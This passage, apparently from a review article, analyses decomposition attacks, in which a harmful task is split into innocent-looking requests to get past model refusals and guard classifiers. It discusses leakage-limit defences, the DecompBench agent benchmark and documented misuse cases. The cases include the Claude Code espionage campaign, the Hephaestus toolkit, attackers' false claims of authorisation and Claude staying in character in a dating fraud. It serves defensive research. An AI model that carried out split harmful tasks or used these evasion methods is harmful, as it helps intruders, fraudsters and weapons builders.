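PAIR also triggered three to seven times as many flags as decomposition. At the low end, decomposition with Llama on biology triggered about one flag in 33 attacks, so a provider that blocked users after several flags would rarely stop it. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR does worse because its prompt has two conflicting aims, to get past the filters and to obtain a clear answer to a question that the filters reject. Decomposition can gain some information from every reply.

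Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment for the version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, three attacker models, four strong models and more filters than before. Decomposition again beat PAIR on average, including against a model with extra refusal training.

It also beat PAIR against a model that had gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had reduced that model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 82% to 44%, which is still well above guessing. The result shows that an attacker can exploit the knowledge that incomplete unlearning leaves behind, but it doesn't show that thorough removal would fail.

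One example shows that the two kinds of attacker differ in their goals rather than their methods. On one question, decomposition raised the probability the small model gave to the right answer from 10% to 98.5%. PAIR reached 80% on the same question by presenting it as harmless research. The strong model's reply looked safe, so a test for forbidden outputs would have recorded a failed jailbreak, even though the attacker had learned the answer.

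Decomposition often failed when the small model wrote poor questions. Some left out context that the strong model needed, particularly in cybersecurity, where many problems depend on a specific piece of code. Others repeated the original question. A question about a plain fact may not split into useful parts. Such questions were more common in chemistry, which may be one reason for the lower leakage there.

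The absolute amounts of leakage are less reliable than the comparison with PAIR. Neither version includes a control in which the small model answers its own smaller questions, so some of the measured leakage could come from its own reasoning or from growing overconfidence. The chemistry averages are close to the 0.35 nats that would result if a model started evenly split between the answers and became certain of one at random. In Brown and colleagues' later test, which included this control, the small model gained little real knowledge this way.

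WMDP also leaves out truly dangerous material, so the experiment shows that splitting questions can get information past a filter, but not how much this would help with a real weapons project.

### Setting a limit on leakage

Blocking forbidden outputs doesn't stop an inferential adversary, so Glukhov and colleagues propose a different goal for defences, called information censorship. The provider chooses a leakage limit ε and a number of questions k. A defence meets the goal if average leakage stays at or below ε for any k questions the attacker asks and any prior beliefs the attacker holds from a specified set.

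Only what an attacker learns about forbidden answers counts towards the limit. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) instead measures the leakage from each query using ordinary mutual information. By that measure, a service would also leak information if it made an attacker confident of something harmless.

A simple randomised mechanism can meet the leakage limit, ε, for a single question. The service returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise sends an uninformative one, such as a blank. It sets t to ε divided by the largest average leakage any question could cause without the mechanism, or to 1 if that leakage is already below ε. If the worst question leaks 1.15 nats on average and the limit is 0.115 nats, the service gives the real reply one time in ten.

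The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't protect against every individual attack. The real reply gets through one time in ten, and the attacker then gains the full 1.15 nats. An attacker who can repeat the question, with a fresh random draw each time, has a 90% chance of getting a real reply within 22 attempts. To limit leakage across many questions, the provider has to make t much smaller or remember what it has already answered.

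### Adding up several answers

Checking every possible set of k questions would be impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues try to derive a leakage limit for k questions from the limit for one, ε. Under their theorem, total leakage is at most kε plus a correction for dependence between the answers.

A small example shows why the correction is necessary. Suppose the forbidden answer is "yes" if two coin flips match and "no" if they differ. Either flip alone leaks nothing about the answer. Someone who learns both flips knows the answer, so the combination leaks 0.69 nats if "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand.

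According to the paper, the correction disappears if the true answer fully determines each reply, so the total leakage is at most the sum of the leakage from each reply. This holds for ordinary mutual information but not for the paper's own measure, as the four-option example shows. Suppose the service truthfully answers whether each of the three wrong options is right, and returns a blank to everything else. The attacker expects a "no" to any one of these questions with probability 3/4, so the average leakage per question is 3/4 × 0.096, or 0.072 nats. The attacker expects "no" to all three with probability 1/4, so the average leakage from asking all three is 1/4 × 1.39, or 0.347 nats. This exceeds the sum for the three separate questions, 0.216 nats, even though the true answer determines every reply and the correction is zero.

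The error is in the last step of the proof, which treats a sum over the forbidden answers as if it covered all answers. With the measure as defined, a limit on each answer doesn't guarantee a proportionate limit on their combination, even in the case the paper presents as favourable. A provider could avoid the problem by limiting ordinary mutual information instead, but would then have to restrict some harmless learning too.

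### What the limit costs ordinary users

If blanks are useless, a service that applies the randomised mechanism to a question keeps a share t of its usefulness on that question. At t = 10%, a student and an attacker who ask for the same thing each get a blank nine times out of ten.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound on how useful a reply can be under any defence that meets the limit, and this proof doesn't depend on the faulty step above. They measure usefulness by how much the user learns about the answer to their own question. A reply can help by revealing something about the attacker's question that also bears on the user's, or something about the user's question that even the attacker's answer would leave open. The user can't learn more than the amount the reply reveals about the attacker's question plus everything about the user's question that the attacker's answer would leave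 open.

The proof then divides what the reply reveals about the attacker's question into information about forbidden answers and information about permitted ones. The defence keeps the first part at or below ε. The result is:

user's gain ≤ ε + what the attacker's answer would leave unknown about the user's question + what the reply reveals about permitted answers to the attacker's question

This holds for every forbidden question and every prior belief that the defence covers, so whichever gives the smallest total sets the limit.

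A student might ask about part A for a course. Anyone who knew the complete forbidden result would also know A, so the middle term is zero. If every answer to the attacker's question counts as forbidden, the last term is also zero, and the student can learn at most ε. Resolving a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers takes 0.69 nats, so if ε is 0.1, the student would get at most about a seventh of that.

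For a question about cooking, the middle term is large because knowing the forbidden answer gives no information about recipes, so the limit has no effect. Glukhov and colleagues call the trade-off inevitable, but the theorem establishes a loss of usefulness only for users whose questions overlap with a forbidden one, namely those who make matched benign requests.

A large last term could in principle allow the service to be more useful. But in the multiple-choice test, all the permitted answers are wrong, so the service could take advantage of this only by making people more confident in something false.

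### What the provider would need to know

The guarantee covers only the prior beliefs that the provider has included, and the provider can't observe what an attacker believes. In the table of examples, an answer that raises the attacker's belief to 0.9 leaks 1.15 nats if that belief started at 0.25 and 6.12 nats if it started at 0.001. To keep the average leakage at 0.115 nats, the randomised mechanism could answer only 10% of the time in the first case and 1.9% in the second. Leakage grows without limit as the starting belief approaches zero, so a provider that tried to cover every possible belief would have to stop answering.

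Leakage also depends on what the attacker already knows. In the coin example, the second flip reveals nothing to a newcomer but everything to someone who knows the first. A provider that judged leakage by what a newcomer could learn would release the second flip freely. But an attacker may have learned the first part from a textbook, a colleague or another company's model.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* compares its approach to differential privacy, a method that adds noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. The comparison is partly apt. Removing names from a dataset failed to protect privacy because people could combine the remaining details, and filtering single answers fails for much the same reason. Differential privacy instead limits the effect of each person's record, whatever the attacker already knows. The overall statistics can still be useful because they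 don't depend much on any one record. Hiding dangerous knowledge is different, because an ordinary user may need the very fact being hidden.

In a narrower setting, researchers can avoid the problem of not knowing what an adversary already believes. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies how an adversary infers secrets about a model's context from its benign outputs, and assumes the adversary starts out knowing how likely each possible context is. A provider worried about misuse could test its defence against small models whose beliefs it can read, as Glukhov and colleagues did. But those models may know very different things from a human attacker.

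Even if these beliefs were known, the provider would have to find the question that leaks most. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies a related problem for single prompts and a fixed test of what counts as a leak. Anyone who has a leaking prompt can quickly confirm that it leaks. Certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete for general models that respond deterministically, so no known method is fast in every case. Some restricted kinds of model are easier to certify.

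Testing a random sample of prompts can easily miss leaks. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and recorded the replies to all 4,096 prompts in a test set. In 30 combinations of model and secret, at least one prompt caused a leak. Testing 256 prompts at random would be expected to find no leak in 41% of those combinations. A provider concerned about split tasks would also have to consider sets of prompts and everything an attacker might infer from them.

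The provider must also list in advance which questions are forbidden and which answers to them count, because the limit covers only the dangers on that list. And it must know how many questions each attacker has asked. An attacker with ten accounts that the provider can't link can ask ten times as many questions as the per-account limit allows. Sun and colleagues later derived a separate trade-off for this situation.

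## Agents with tools: the DecompBench experiment

An AI agent is a language model that can operate tools such as a terminal, a database or a messaging service. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one. An attacker who splits a task into several requests to a chatbot still has to combine the answers. If the requests go to an agent, each one leads to an action that changes a file, a record or a message in a working system, so the harm can happen there without the attacker combining anything.

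The system also carries information from one part to the next. An agent that starts part B in a new conversation has no memory of part A, but the file that part A produced is still on the system.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, studied this situation with DecompBench, a collection of 253 harmful tasks for agents. They cite a 2025 espionage campaign, which used Claude Code, as a sign that attackers already work this way. The test environment contains ordinary office software, including a PostgreSQL database, the code-hosting service GitLab and the file-sharing service OwnCloud.

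### Building tasks that can be divided

Each task must meet four conditions. The whole task must be harmful. It must take several dependent steps, so that no single action completes it. No part may be a harmful instruction by itself, but the parts together must achieve the harmful goal. The whole task must also be too hard for a weak model to complete alone.

Earlier work started from existing tasks. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took harmful tasks that fit in a single prompt and spread them over several turns of a conversation. Kothamasu and colleagues argue that such tasks may not divide cleanly. One piece may still reveal the purpose, or the sequence may not resemble how an attacker would work. A model that refuses a badly divided task might then seem safer than it is.

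They therefore built their tasks from small actions. Automated tools extracted 335 capabilities from the services' documentation, each a single neutral action such as querying a table or posting a message. Each entry records the action's possible roles, the data it needs and what it produces.

The researchers then wrote 101 task templates by hand, in eight categories that include data theft, financial crime and tampering with evidence. Each template is a dependency graph, a diagram whose arrows link the steps without forming a loop. An arrow from step A to step C means C needs something A produces. If another arrow runs from step B to C, C has to wait for both A and B, which can happen in either order.

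A program turned the templates into specific tasks by giving each step a capability with a suitable role. The program inserted a conversion step where one step's output didn't fit the next step's input. Some steps were optional, so one template could produce graphs of different lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected implausible combinations, and GPT-4o described the goal of each remaining graph in ordinary language. The researchers checked all the finished tasks by hand.

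The graphs show that a task has several steps, but the agents don't receive those steps as instructions. GPT-4o separately split each finished task into parts, using only the task and a description of the environment, which an attacker might also have. This produced 1,522 parts, three to nine per task, with an average of six.

### Refusals and completed tasks

Kothamasu and colleagues gave each task to seven models in two forms. In one, the agent received the whole task in a single prompt. In the other, it received the parts in order, and the researchers cleared the conversation history after each part. They reset the environment between tasks but not between parts.

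A task counted as complete only if it passed every checkpoint. About three quarters of the checkpoints are fixed rules that check the system directly, such as whether a particular database row exists. The rest were judged wholly or partly by GPT-4o, which agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its parts. The last column shows the remaining tasks, which the agent attempted but didn't complete.

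| Model | Whole task: refused | Whole task: completed | Parts: refused | Parts: completed | Parts: attempted, not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
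| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

The figures for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each. With 253 tasks, a completion rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the large changes between the two forms.

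It is less clear how much of the change comes from splitting, because the whole tasks and the parts also differ in wording. GPT-4o wrote both, with instructions to name the harmful act directly in the whole tasks and to write nothing in the parts that a safety-trained model would flag. No agent received all the parts in one conversation, or the whole task in equally mild language. The drop in refusals therefore combines the effects of dividing the task, changing its wording and clearing the history.

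Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of the models on the 365 tasks from *Unsafer in Many Turns*. Splitting those tasks reduced GPT-5 mini's refusals from 46.0% to 24.4% and raised its completion rate from 32.6% to 48.5%. The changes for GPT-5 mini were much larger on DecompBench, which fits the argument for building divisible tasks from the start. But DecompBench's unsplit tasks also provoked more refusals, so there was more room for a drop. Dividing existing tasks can evidently work well too, since splitting added 21 points to Qwen3-Coder-30B's completion rate on the older tasks and only 16 on DecompBench.

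### Failures that have nothing to do with safety

An agent that can't do a task may appear to have behaved safely. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), Ma, Zhu and colleagues found that several agents refused the longest tasks more often than the shortest. They attribute this to the agents' limited planning ability, which led to failures that resembled refusals. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, avoids this confusion by recording each decision as safe, unsafe or neither.

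In DecompBench, a failure counts as a refusal only if the agent explicitly declines. By this standard, lack of ability explains 68% to 97% of the failures on split tasks, depending on the model. On whole tasks, refusals explain at least 88% of the failures for every model except Qwen3-Coder-30B. No single kind of error dominated, but the most common one for four of the seven models was using a service incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command.

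The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed fewer split tasks than the companies' small, older ones. Kothamasu and colleagues read through the agents' actions and attribute the difference to overthinking, but refusals also matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5 mini's and its refusal rate was 11 points higher, so refusals could account for about half of the gap. They could account for a third of the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The higher refusal rates may be a sign of better safeguards, but the newest models still refused only about one split task in six or seven.

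Splitting can also make a task easier. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21% of the whole tasks that it didn't refuse, compared with 33% of the split ones. An attacker might therefore split a task even when using a model that rarely refuses.

Failed attempts can still do harm. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% of the split tasks but passed 61.9% of all checkpoints, so it made many of the intended changes in tasks it didn't finish. In 57% of GPT-5 mini's failed attempts, the first error came in the last third of the sequence. A real attacker could also rewrite the part that failed and try again, whereas the experiment used one fixed split for each task.

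To test the fourth condition, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusal training. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it also failed to complete any and passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints. The researchers don't report how this model did on the parts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success on split tasks required a stronger model. Jones and colleagues included that comparison when they tested combined models.

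Llama 3.1 8B is also a weak model to compare against. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, completed more than half of the split tasks, so an attacker who could run it might not need a commercial service.

### Are the parts harmless or only unrecognised?

The third condition, that every part is harmless by itself, is the hardest to verify. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three safety classifiers, also called guard models, on each of the 1,522 parts without the rest of its task. On average over three settings, Llama Guard 4 passed 97.3% of the parts, Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%.

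Even with these figures, many tasks could fail the condition, because one harmful part is enough to violate it. Each guard flagged between 41 and 53 parts. If every part a guard flagged came from a different task, between 16% and 21% of the tasks would fail by the guards' standard.

One person labelled a random sample of 150 parts and agreed with the guards on 94.7% to 98.7% of them, but high agreement is almost inevitable when nearly every part gets the same label. If the person and a guard had each independently passed 97% of the parts at random, they would still have agreed on about 94%. At that rate, a sample of 150 would contain only four or five flagged parts, too few to show whether the guards can recognise a harmful one.

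Results from another benchmark suggest that guard models often fail to recognise a harmful task even when they see all of it. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, gave guard models the steps of 2,653 harmful tasks for agents. No guard flagged more than 5% of the first steps. When the guards received all the steps of a task together, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% of the tasks, and the version of Qwen3Guard that DecompBench used flagged 16%. If a guard misses five out of six complete harmful tasks, its failure to flag one part is little evidence that the part is harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues report no guard results for their own whole tasks. Those results would have shown whether these guards recognise such harms at all.

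One likely reason is that developers trained these guards mainly to moderate text. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes Llama Guard and its successors as content moderators that don't assess what an action does or whether it can be undone. Ollama, a site that distributes models, lists the built-in harm categories of Granite Guardian 4.1 as social bias, jailbreaks, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and general harm. None specifically covers unauthorised changes to a system.

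Other guards do much better on agents' actions, though they also wrongly flag some safe ones. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested guards that judge one proposed action at a time but can also read the user's request and the earlier steps. On actions from a set of mostly malicious tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 89% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 28% of the safe ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 83% and wrongly flagged 17%.

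In their main experiment, they rewrote the same actions as shell commands, the text instructions that a terminal accepts, without changing what the actions did. On another set of tasks, this raised the false-positive rate of TS-Guard, a specialised guard, from 7.8% to 29%. Whether a part counts as benign can thus depend on which guard is used and how the command is written, even when its effect is the same.

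### What makes an action harmless

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that checks on text are the wrong tool for judging actions. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them, so a check can in principle find the harm in the text. But the same command to delete an account can be routine maintenance or sabotage. Whether an action a is permitted depends on whether the authority it uses, auth(a), is contained in G, the authority the user has granted. The source of the instruction matters too, since an agent may be following text that an outsider planted in a document.

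*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use such information when they have it. The researchers wrote 300 pairs of situations with the same proposed action, where one fact, such as whether an authorisation covers the action, makes it safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. When asked to judge the action, DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 0.4% of the safe actions and 53.3% of the unsafe ones. When it could choose its own next step, it took the proposed action in every safe case and in 89.2% of the unsafe ones. All six models tested responded less to the deciding fact when choosing an action than when judging one.

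These results support the view that an action's wording isn't enough to determine whether it is safe. They also qualify Li and Zhao's claim that training can't make a model safe in this respect, because the models made some use of the deciding fact when it was available. An agent given one part of a split task, with its history cleared, may not have such a fact.

"Benign in isolation" can therefore mean at least three things for an action: the instruction may look ordinary, the user may have permission for the action, or the action may do no damage unless others follow. DecompBench's guard test covers only the first. GPT-4o was told to produce parts that would escape notice, but those parts weren't necessarily benign in the other two senses. Some may do the damage themselves under an innocent description. Such an attack relies on disguise as well as splitting, and checking each action's effect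 could catch it without any record of earlier actions.

*SEAM* (2026) uses a stricter definition for agents that operate a computer through its screens. If I is the user's instruction and o₁, …, oₙ are the screens the agent sees, then:

harm(I) = false, and harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, but harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

Here the user's stated task is harmless too, and the danger appears only when the agent connects facts from different screens. Each task has a harmless twin in which one fact is different and the same final action is safe. Comparing the two shows whether an agent that stops has recognised the danger or is just cautious, since a cautious agent would stop in both versions. DecompBench has no such twins, so it can't show whether the newest closed models refused 15% to 17% of split tasks because they recognised the danger or because they were generally cautious.

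Permission checks alone don't solve the problem of splitting. Li and Zhao propose a mechanism outside the model that compares each action with the authority granted. This would stop any action that exceeds the user's permissions, but an employee may be entitled to take each step of a harmful task separately, in which case every action passes. Organisations have long dealt with this by forbidding certain combinations, for example by not letting the person who enters a payment also approve it. Enforcing such a rule requires a record of who took the earlier steps. The organisation that runs the database may have that record even when the AI company sees only unconnected conversations, if the agent's actions can be traced to the same person.

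## Task splitting in documented attacks, 2025 and 2026

The espionage campaign that Kothamasu and colleagues cite as a precedent is the best-known case of task splitting outside the laboratory. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025, spent ten days working out its extent and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at a handful of them.

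### The espionage campaign

The attackers built an automated system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, according to Anthropic. The operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing.

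Software outside the individual sessions connected them. It tracked each attack's progress, collected the results and used them to choose the next requests. Claude also kept notes in files, which let the operators resume an attack days later or hand it to colleagues. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the use of stolen passwords. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

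Many of the ordinary-looking tasks were harmful by themselves. Trying a stolen password on a company's server is an intrusion even if nothing follows, unless the owner has agreed to a test. A service that required proof of that agreement could have stopped such tasks one at a time. Splitting made the false claim of permission harder to detect, because an instance of Claude working on one task had little information about the other targets or what the operators did with the stolen data.

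It isn't clear how much the splitting mattered. Anthropic's account describes Claude in one passage as dividing the attacks into tasks, and in another as carrying out tasks for a larger system that managed the attack. If an instance of Claude did the dividing, it must have had access to much of the plan, and the cover story is a more likely reason for its cooperation than the splitting.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak of this activity, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. An attacker working more slowly could have avoided that signal.

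### Doubts about the company's account

Outside experts mostly questioned how much Claude had done and complained that Anthropic had published little evidence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, help other organisations find out whether the same group has attacked them. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and that Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt".

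The attribution to China was also hard to check. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence for it, CyberScoop reported. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country doesn't support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

Experts were less doubtful about the task splitting. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the AI lecturer Seun Ajao called the story overstated but said the task splitting was one of the details that "ring true". Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, also thought the attackers had got past the safeguards mainly by splitting up their tasks and presenting them as legitimate tests. She was sceptical of the 90% figure and suggested that existing scripts and frameworks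 could have been about as efficient.

Mitrokotsa's suggestion concerns misuse uplift. The published evidence can't settle it, because nobody outside the group knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without Claude. The group relied mainly on freely available hacking tools, so Claude mostly contributed labour and speed. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

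The doubts about autonomy are less convincing now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes individual operators who handled dozens of victims at the same time and completed some break-ins within two or three hours. It also gives indicators of compromise for many of its cases.

### Attackers' own logs

Attackers' mistakes provide evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies' own reports. Programming assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

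Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes the collection as "a significant corpus". In it, the researchers found attackers who had got past safeguards by splitting risky work across sessions and files. They also found simpler methods:

- Some attackers just claimed to own the system they were attacking, which was one of the most common methods.
- Some described the work as a hacking contest or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software.
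- Some wrote a blanket authorisation into the files that the assistant consults in every session, so they didn't have to repeat the lie.

Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, gives splitting the most prominence, but the researchers themselves give at least as much weight to false claims of ownership. Their descriptions show that splitting works for real attackers, but not how often attackers use it or how often it fails.

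The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that can run an attack from first scouting to lasting access without human help. Its makers defined more than a dozen agents with separate roles and 15 written procedures. No agent received the whole objective, and the instructions used neutral words for hostile acts. Cisco Talos found that the operators had broken into several systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that the models had objected.

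Hephaestus closely resembles the split tasks in DecompBench, and in both it is equally hard to tell how much of the effect came from dividing the work and how much from mild wording. Work can also be divided among agents for reasons other than evasion. In one case that Anthropic describes, a lead agent divided scouting work among many others so that they could run in parallel, as legitimate developers also do.

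The logs also contain refusals, some of which came too late. One operator said he was testing his home network's protection against floods of traffic, and the model supplied a basic tool for producing them. The model had access to the earlier messages and began to object as the real purpose became clear, but by then the operator already had the tool and appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

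Another operator spent a long time trying to persuade a commercial model to look for weaknesses in other people's apps, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. For that step, the commercial model may have added almost nothing to what the operator could do without it. Refusals were more effective in other cases. Cisco Talos describes models that asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to change live systems, even when the user mentioned a bug bounty.

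### Work spread over several sessions

Anthropic's 2026 cases include a rough comparison between direct and split requests. An Iranian operator built spying software aimed at people in Iran, using free accounts registered to 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into ordinary-looking web-development requests and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the split requests, so the size of the difference is unknown.

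Some of the operator's pieces, such as a web page, could have had innocent uses. Others, such as a fake login page that sends visitors' passwords to the page's owner, were harmful by themselves. A better check on single outputs could have caught the login page. The operator used Claude for engineering and testing, not to run the live attacks.

A group in northern Yemen came closer to a true decomposition attack. It used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket and other missiles, hid what the software was for, and split the work so that no single session revealed the group's full intent. Software that steers and stabilises a flying vehicle also has civilian uses, so some of the requests could have matched a drone engineer's. The safeguards blocked many requests but let others through.

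The group already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, assigning separate instances to coding, research and review. A test rocket apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic found the accounts during internal investigations into suspected weapons development and banned them. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude, so the ban couldn't undo all of Claude's help.

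The most ordinary requests came from someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic called the requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches "individually mundane". They were harmful because the likely customer was the Russian government and defence industry. The deception was aimed mainly at suppliers, who received emails that concealed the final user.

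But the same buyer had Claude write briefings that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls. A monitor could have found this purpose by reading the rest of the account's work, but would have had no grounds to act on a single price quote. Claude mainly did clerical work, such as looking up prices for about 40 items per tender. The case shows that harmless requests can serve a harmful project without requiring much expertise from the model.

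### Many accounts, and accounts with many users

An operator can use many accounts without splitting a task. One in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Each time, a program requested a batch of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The reported totals of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories amount to about 100 batches, or three or four per account.

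Every batch contained complete fabricated stories, so one batch provided most of the evidence needed for a check. The extra accounts helped the operator evade usage limits and detection, but didn't make the requests any more harmless. Anthropic has since built detectors for the operation's patterns of activity, which might identify the operator if they open a new account.

In a dating-app fraud, most of the evidence was outside the conversations. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, but the users had to pay to keep sending messages and thought they were talking to real people. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

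The studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to edit profile pictures, so no provider handled the whole operation. But each conversation was harmful on its own because it deceived a person, and a check with information about what the customer believed could have detected the harm immediately. Most of the accounts had links to Chinese proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general signs of account abuse.

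Unrelated people may also send requests through the same account. One reseller's account served more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the hacker's requests were mixed with those customers' own.

These cases are a problem for defences that keep a history for each user, because those defences treat each account as one person. When requests come through a reseller or a stolen key, the defence may flag an innocent customer for someone else's requests. It may also miss an attacker whose requests make up only a small part of the account's activity.

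Another reseller platform served virologists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. This routing resembles the combinations of models that Jones and colleagues tested. Anthropic doesn't claim that the virologists intended harm.

The investigation of that platform began when a biology classifier blocked a single request for help with a funding application. That request alone couldn't have revealed the wider network, but the block gave human investigators a reason to look further. Anthropic banned the accounts they found, but the operator regained access within days.

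### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The company uses "illicit distillation" to mean covert, large-scale copying of a model's abilities without permission. It argues that the copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, even if few of the collected answers concern biology or hacking. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

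Distillation resembles a decomposition attack in that the forbidden result, a copied model, comes from combining many answers that may each be permissible. The table uses Anthropic's figures to estimate how much each account contributed to four campaigns.

| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | busiest day | about 860 |
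| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | about 6 |

The averages differ widely, but they are rough because some accounts may have been active for only part of the period. The calculation for Zhipu also assumes that the accounts and exchanges are from the same ten days. A daily limit per account might have stopped Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's sent no more requests on average than a casual user might.

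Moonshot's traffic was also hard to tell from ordinary use because real customers had written the requests. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers and saved exchanges for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

The customers who wrote those requests had no part in the copying. Each message served both the customer's purpose and the copier's, so the attack request and its matched benign request were identical. Even a perfect judge of the customers' intentions couldn't have identified the attack from their requests.

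Other distillation traffic was easier to recognise. Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such attempts, and it also looks for irregular activity and for metadata that links accounts to proxy networks. It can then require the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Even a large ban may have little lasting effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

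A provider that can detect distillation may still miss a small split task. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, enough to reveal patterns in timing, wording and account details. Someone who splits a task into three requests may send each from a different account, which leaves the provider far less to compare.

### Which cases become public

Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds cases through its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information, so its reports won't include attackers who leave nothing for any of these to find. The Talos collection may include people whom no AI company caught, but everyone in it left their logs exposed. Careful attackers are probably underrepresented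 in both.

Providers can publish only the attacks they catch, which could badly distort the apparent mix of methods. Suppose 100 attackers lie about their authority and another 100 split their work into requests that really are harmless. If a provider catches 40% of those who lie and 2% of those who split, it can publish 40 cases of lying and 2 of splitting, even though the methods are equally common. The shortage of attacks split into harmless requests in published reports is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, though it doesn't show that they are common.

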